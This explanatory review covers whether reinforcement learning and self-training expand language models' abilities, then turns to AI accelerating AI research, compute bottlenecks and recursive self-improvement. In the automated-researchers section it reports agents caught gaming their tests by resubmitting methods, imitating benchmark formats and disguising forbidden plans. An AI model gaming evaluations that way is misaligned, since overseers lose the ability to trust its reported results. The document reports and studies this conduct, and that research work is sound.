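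Lucky guesses could explain part of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64 percent of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the models' reasoning on the hardest of the rest. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

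Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not teach new reasoning, and that the base model sets the limit. Their results are less uniform than this suggests. They compared six training algorithms, and all the trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500. Three were also marginally ahead on the new competition problems. The clearest losses came with longer training.

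Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. Training can therefore extend the range of problems a small model can solve, at least when the solutions come from a stronger model. They suggest that reinforcement learning does less because there are too many possible texts to search at random. The search has to rely on the model's pretrained tendencies to produce any correct answers, and this limits which solutions it generates.

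### The case for new ability

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given, and it solved problems that the base model had failed every time. It could also solve graph-colouring puzzles of sizes it had not trained on. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes ProRL as the clearest evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

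Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since it made pass@256 worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment. ProRL also limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, and it replaced that copy from time to time. A drift penalty alone didn't help Yue and colleagues, whose model ended up with a much lower pass@128. The varied tasks or the replacement of the reference copy may explain the difference, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell which.

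Strozzi also warns that tasks that appear "never solved" may not have been sampled enough. In his experiment, some kinds of task had a success rate of zero when he measured three to five examples, but 5 to 38 percent when he measured more.

### Gains and losses behind one average

By 2026 researchers were tracking results on individual problems, because a falling average can hide gains on some of them. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, sampling 256 answers to each. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. After 20 passes through the training data, the model no longer solved 152 of those, but it solved 38 of the other 265.

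They attribute the losses to training on problems that the model can already solve. The model typically attempts each training problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, and the true success rate is near one in eight, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100 percent. More training on the problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise its pass@256, and each update also makes its answers less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping early would have avoided much of the loss and lowered pass@1 only slightly.

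When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they report. Many of those problems were already within the model's ability, though, since it will often fail eight times in a row on a problem it solves 5 percent of the time.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall mostly on problems the base model rarely solves. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the model samples the rare correct one often enough to reinforce it. Problem A in the example above would be a typical case.

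Other recent runs show no loss. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, so there was no crossover. They still read the result as sharpening, partly because the base model could already solve nearly every problem, and partly because faulty and sound reasoning did not become easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity.

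A rise in pass@256 could mean that self-training added ability or that it made existing ability more reliable. If a model solves a problem in 0.3 percent of samples, its pass@256 on that problem is 54 percent. Raising the rate to 1 percent lifts pass@256 to 92 percent, even though the model could already solve the problem.

### Self-training with an exact checker

Strozzi's experiment is closer to a self-improvement loop than most of this work, because its self-training rounds use no stronger model or human-written solutions. Each task is a text transformation, such as turning a full name into initials. The model sees two input-output examples and has to write a program, in a small language for transforming text, that also works on inputs it hasn't seen. An interpreter runs the program, so the checking is exact. In each round the model writes programs for new tasks and trains on the ones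 that work, much as in STaR.

Strozzi distinguishes amplification from compounding. In amplification, the model gets better at producing solutions its starting version could already find with enough attempts. Compounding would show up as gains that grow from round to round, or as a trained model that solves more problems than the starting version even when both get many attempts.

He ran two rounds of self-training on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and repeated the experiment with four different random seeds. He used 200 test tasks at each of two difficulty levels. On the easy tasks, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The table shows the results of one run, in percent.

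| Tasks | Starting model, pass@8 | Trained model, pass@8 | Starting model, pass@64 | Trained model, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Hard | 38.0 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The starting model outperformed the trained one at 64 samples in all four runs and at both levels. On the easy tasks, going from 8 to 64 samples added 22 points for the starting model but only 8.5 for the trained one, whose extra samples more often repeated earlier attempts.

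The crossover is the more convincing part of this result. Two rounds give little evidence about whether gains accelerate, and the first run's gains on hard tasks grew slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points, when Strozzi averaged over six ways of splitting the examples. The experiment also covers only one small model and one artificial language. Strozzi adds that the method may rule out compounding, since it trains only on programs the model has already found and gives the model no reason to explore. ProRL is a very different test because it trains for thousands of steps.

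### When an untrained model seems to improve

Counting newly solved problems can overstate what a model gained from training, because a problem it solves very rarely may go unsolved in one run and be solved in the next by luck. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B twice on 60 recent AIME problems, with 128 samples per problem and no training between runs. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first run, but in the second it solved seven of those 25, each in only one of the 128 samples.

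Requiring two right answers instead of one reduces false gains but doesn't eliminate them. The stricter rule removed all seven in the first comparison. Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison using 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which make 110 before-and-after pairs. On average, the model still seemed to gain 5.8 percent of the unsolved problems under the stricter rule, compared with 17.6 percent under the original one.

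These figures cast doubt on some of the gains that Chen, Zheng and colleagues reported. After two passes of training, their model solved 70 of the 265 problems the base model had missed, or 26 percent, but it solved only three of the 70 five or more times. The models, problems and numbers of samples differ, so we can't simply subtract one rate from the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single new success is weak evidence. Their count of losses is stronger evidence, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

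To get a more reliable baseline, Xu and colleagues pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem. They then tested each problem for a rise in its success rate, correcting for the number of tests. As a check, they set aside each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. They found no gains in any of the 11 cases.

They compared training methods using problems from the same source, similar amounts of training data, three rounds of training and the same evaluation. One version of the model trained on its own solutions that agreed with a majority vote, a second on its own solutions that matched an answer key, and a third on solutions by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, that also matched the key. Of the 60 problems, the base model had never solved ten in 1,408 samples and had solved another 12 between one and five times.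 Where there were three runs, the table lists them in order.

| Source of the training solutions | Change in accuracy, points | Improved, of the 22 | Improved, of the 10 never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Own, answer key | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Stronger teacher | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 3, 4, 2 |

The teacher improved 8 to 11 of the 22 rarely solved problems, while self-training improved 0 to 2. The teacher also raised accuracy more overall, but its extra benefit on the rarely solved problems remained after a statistical model accounted for this. Of the ten never-solved problems, the teacher improved five across all the runs and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

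Both kinds of self-training also made the model less reliable on some problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the version trained with the answer key stopped reliably solving 106 that it had solved before, even though its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run. An untrained model evaluated the same number of times seemed to lose about eight.

The study is good evidence about short self-training, and Xu and colleagues don't claim more than that. They trained one model for about 270 steps, changing only a small set of added weights. If the model's success rate on a problem it had never solved rose to 2.4 percent, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would probably miss a ten-thousandfold rise from one in a million to one in a hundred.

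### Combining known skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do. If it sometimes solves the whole task, training can make it succeed more often. If it can carry out each step but not combine them, the problem is composition. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it has to learn those first.

Qu tested this on small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each model first learned the operations separately, and some versions also saw examples of the two combined. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only fully correct solutions to new combinations of two to four operations. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent, were as follows.

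| Combined examples | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

Without any examples that combined the two operations, the model could do each one almost perfectly but never solved a problem that required both, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. With 100 such examples, it succeeded occasionally, and training then raised both its reliability and the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts.

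Reinforcement learning can build on very rare successes. Gemma-3-1B also had no combined examples and solved none of the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning. But it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and after training it solved 47.6 percent of the test problems on a single attempt. Someone testing the model with 64 samples would have concluded that the ability was new, but the training logs show that it grew out of a very rare one.

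Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a model needs examples of combined skills to learn to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had seen two-part examples first. But in an experiment by L. Yuan and colleagues, which Qu describes, models that had learned two functions separately learned to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. Qu's results suggest that these findings may differ because a model needs a few successes to learn from, and whether it finds them without examples depends on the model and the task.

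Models can learn to combine skills in ways that don't appear in the training data. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small model learned Countdown number puzzles from a training set that excluded all puzzles of the form A/B + C and longer puzzles built on that pattern. It still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write expressions of this form but almost never did for the puzzles that needed them. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect on problems made by joining simpler ones. Training on two-part problems gave a 4-billion-parameter model 69.4 percent accuracy on three-part ones, compared with 40.3 percent for ordinary training.

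These results weaken the claim that pretraining sets a fixed limit on a model's abilities. Even if reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept or proof technique missing from the pretraining data, as Tang and colleagues argue, a model can still combine familiar ones into a solution it would not have found before.

### When reliability amounts to a new ability

For most purposes, a skill that appears once in a million samples is absent. A user would need about 690,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once, and would then have to recognise it among the failures. If training raises the rate to 50 percent, the model can in practice do something it couldn't do before, even though the change counts as amplification. Qu makes the same point about a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000. Both are within the model's reach, but the second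 takes far more work to find.

Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task in 0.7²⁰ of attempts, or about one in 1,250, and has only a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent, the model completes the task 82 percent of the time. Pass@64 on the whole task would rise from 5 percent to nearly 100, even though pass@64 on the single steps would show no improvement because it was already close to 100 percent.

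Losing one skill can also make a model fail at tasks that combine it with others. If a task requires solving both A and B from the first example, the base model succeeds 2.5 percent of the time and the trained model never does, even though its average score is higher.

How much the crossover matters therefore depends on how people use the model. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer and can't check it. In this example, the base model is better for someone who can generate 64 attempts and run a proof checker on them, because the checker will pick out the rare success.

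A self-improvement loop needs both kinds of performance. Reliable answers benefit its users, but the trained model in the example no longer produces right answers to problem A, so more rounds of training on A can't restore them.

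## What does this imply for AI that builds better AI?

The loops described so far train one model on one kind of task. AI companies also use models for AI research itself, which includes proposing training methods, writing code and running the experiments that lead to the next model. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines could start an "intelligence explosion". The limits of self-training are the basis of a sceptical reply:

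1. A model can improve only with feedback that is better than its current output.
2. A model's own judgment provides such feedback, but only up to a point.
3. The decisive parts of AI research, such as choosing which problems to work on, have no cheap outside check.
4. AI that improves AI will therefore level off, or advance no faster than outside tests allow.

The survey by Chen and colleagues summarises the theoretical part of this argument as "self-training without external signal degrades rather than explodes". The sceptics they describe add that current systems lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth solving. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, puts more weight on the resources needed for testing, arguing that even if AI lets engineers write code several times faster, validating their ideas "still requires cluster time, power,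 and clean data".

Chen and colleagues also point out that none of the sceptical results limits how much AI could achieve while people choose the direction of research.

### AI research has outside tests

The evidence on closed loops mostly supports the first two steps, since a model's own judgments tend to stop helping after a few rounds. But AI research is not a closed loop, because researchers measure how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, run it on benchmarks and time its code. These measurements usually expose a bad training method, even if the model that proposed it rated it highly.

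AI-designed improvements have already passed such tests. Chen and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve found faster code for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a language model, and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres.

Their survey also describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop, though people had set the goal and the range of changes it could try. The system changed the data and settings, launched training runs and decided which changes to keep. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system's internal test scores kept reaching new highs while its external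 score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. A closed loop could not have made that correction because it has no external score.

### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much progress AI agents can make on research problems whose results can be scored. They chose ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote down a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

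The program calculated what share of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each benchmark, and took the geometric mean of those shares. If a method achieves 80 percent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53 percent, but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0)^(1/3) = 0.

An agent therefore had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score at all. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

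For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models. The rules banned training on text from stronger models, and 74 percent of the 1,601 proposed methods used the trained model's own outputs. Self-training can therefore produce real improvements when outside tests decide which version to keep. A language model graded the answers in some of these tests, which made them less independent than a proof checker.

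Twenty-eight experienced researchers also contributed 30 ideas to the study, covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment is better evidence that, when tests are cheap, an agent can make up for limited foresight by making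 many attempts, at about $4 an hour.

The agents did about as well in 30 searches where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a human idea. But people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, which is a large part of setting a research direction.

A monitor caught agents trying to cheat on the tests in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported for the faults came from these attempts.

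In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. A model can help improve a stronger one if tests show which changes work.

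Anthropic had reported a similar result earlier in 2026. Nine agents, working for 800 hours in total, closed 97 percent of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000. Measuring that gap requires the correct labels, so these agents also had an outside score.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The most direct evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

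The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

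*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If these estimates are roughly right, AI research at Anthropic has not yet levelled off.

O'Shei objects that faster work does not shorten the wait for results. Suppose each experiment takes two days to prepare and three days to run. If AI made the preparation instant, the cycle would shrink from five days to three, making it only 1.67 times as fast. More chips would allow more experiments at once, but they might not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

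Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

L is research labour, from both people and AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1. If C stays fixed, L has to grow about 3.5 times to double the pace. But enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power.

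That would not be true if labour and computing power were strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. An invented formula with the same weights shows the difference:

pace = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C).

The table gives the pace under each formula when computing power does not grow.

| Research labour | Tadepalli's formula | Strong complements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
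| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.2 |

Existing data do not settle which formula is more accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu of four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of the study's models, labour could substitute for computing power, but in another, which accounted for the size of the most advanced training runs, they were complements.

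Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's finding rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. Computing power could still become a limit later. Tadepalli's argument weakens even this conclusion. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Both formulas give a doubled pace when labour and computing power both double, so the doubling alone isn't evidence against a bottleneck.

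Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when the extra computing power that researchers use for experiments is counted separately. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute is different from the compute used for experiments.

O'Shei mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. With fixed computing power, that would raise the pace 3.9 times under Tadepalli's formula and 2.0 times under the other. The second figure is closer to METR's estimate, but the staff are at least as likely to have overestimated their own productivity.

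### When does a speed-up feed itself?

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, progress need not keep accelerating. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps accelerating progress depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before it.

Suppose the first improvement is 10 points and each improvement leads to another r times as large. If r is 0.5, the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20. If r is 0.9, they add up to 100. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1, and above 1 each improvement is larger than the last.

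METR's report moved Davidson strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. The loop of AI building better AI could weaken if experiments run short of computing power, or if many new methods work, or can be discovered, only in larger training runs.

A new base model can also make self-training more effective, since better pretraining may improve a model's judgment as well as its answers. The evidence for this is mixed. In Song and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better judges, but self-judging improved their answers by only 2 or 3 points at most sizes. Suppose each new base model scores 10 points higher than the last and self-judging adds 2 points to the model it is applied to, without carrying over to the next. After five new base models, the total gain is 52 points, 50 of them from pretraining.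 The gains from self-judging would add up only if each improved model also helped to build a better base model, for example by finding a better training method. That would again depend on tests of the method.

### Choosing which ideas to test

When experiments take a lot of computing power, screening ideas first saves some of it, even if the judge is far from perfect. Suppose one idea in 20 works, so a laboratory needs 20 experiments on average for each success. A judge that passes 60 percent of the good ideas and 30 percent of the bad ones would raise the success rate among tested ideas to 9.5 percent, or one success every 10 to 11 experiments. The experiments catch the bad ideas that the judge passes, though the good ideas it rejects are lost. In a closed loop, by contrast, the judge's mistakes would go straight into the training data.

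*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, using only ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal in 77 percent of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60 percent.

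With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one matched the question.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Progress on those tests therefore does not guarantee better research judgment.

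The human standard is weaker than the 77 percent figure suggests. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, and the benchmark keeps only the clearest cases. Their agreement also does not show that the preferred proposal would have worked. *TastyBench* used a different measure and found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers gain citations, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

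Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used experimental results instead of opinions to compare research ideas. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks, and removed the results from the descriptions. Given the research goal and both descriptions, a model predicted which method had scored higher. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion weights was right on 77.1 percent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. A version that also explained its reasoning was right on 71.35 percent.

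Before training, the small model was right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of its improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form, so the comparison with GPT-5 is more informative. It suggests that a model can learn part of research judgment from the outcomes of past experiments. Those outcomes are also outside information, which other researchers have already produced.

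Mule and colleagues tested a narrow kind of judgment, since the goal and the benchmark were fixed and both methods were finished. Leaderboards also contain few ideas that failed completely, and avoiding such ideas may save the most computing power. Unfinished proposals may be harder to judge. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, in which twelve frontier models were too optimistic about 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions.

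Chen and colleagues also warn that a research loop could have reliable tests and steadily rising scores while working on a problem that no longer matters. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model would stop working on such a problem.

### A proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest another reason that self-improvement levels off. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar threshold for self-improving models, which must be able to adequately describe their own workings, simulate their own behavior, and use the result to change themselves. They call this ability introspection.

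The mathematical basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure Q that receives a program's code and some other input. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

e(x) = Q(e, x) for every input x.

There is a program e that carries out the procedure Q on its own code. If Q simulates and modifies whatever code it receives, then e simulates and modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a self-improving program. They find only partial introspection in current language models. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and a possible necessary condition.

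The theorem proves that such programs exist, but not that AI needs one to build better AI. Sonnet 5 helped train Opus 4.8 without a full description of either model's weights. The proposal also does not explain why the loops in Qi and colleagues' experiments slowed down. Their small model improved again once it received correct verdicts, without more access to its own workings, so poor verdicts were the limit there.

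Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Even a model that could fully inspect itself would therefore have to test many of its changes.

### Two readings of the same evidence

O'Shei reads METR's result as evidence that AI tools help the teams building AI. This is a weaker claim than saying AI can keep improving itself without running into limits.

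The survey by Chen and colleagues gives another reason for caution. AI systems have already outperformed human experts on research that a program can score, but their record is weaker on open-ended research, where someone has to judge whether the work is new, important and well supported. In the ResearchArena study, an automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human conference submission. Reviews that also examined the material behind the papers, and reviews by people, showed that this result was too favourable.

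High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate relies on a version of that index, so it may overstate progress on the open-ended parts of research.

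Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign of rapid automation. A simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck, but allows that one could appear or that the estimates could be wrong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

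Both readings are consistent with fast progress on checkable tasks. Which one is more accurate depends partly on whether AI will improve as quickly at open-ended research. METR's evidence is weakest for that kind of work, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

### How much of the sceptical argument survives

The results on closed loops give good reason to doubt that a model could bootstrap its capability from its own judgments alone. Anthropic's researchers and agents use benchmarks and experiments throughout, so the company's acceleration is not a counterexample.

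But AI research can keep improving without a perfect self-judge, so those results don't show that it will level off. That prediction would need further evidence that experiments are running out of computing power, or that each improvement makes the next one smaller. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave the first possibility open, and METR's single year of faster progress is too short to rule out the second.

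The claim that progress can go no faster than outside tests allow is better supported, but the speed limit depends on how long those tests take. The automated researchers tried about 150 methods per fault because each needed only half an hour of training. If each test took a month and depended on the one before, 150 tests would take more than twelve years. The same AI could therefore greatly speed up research in one area but barely speed it up in another.

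Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that this difference will leave safety research behind. Some harmful behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and may be so rare that researchers need many long runs to measure it. If a failure is too new to have a test, agents have nothing to optimise against. One remedy they suggest is to train models to forecast which safety methods will work, so that researchers can reserve slow experiments for the most promising ones.
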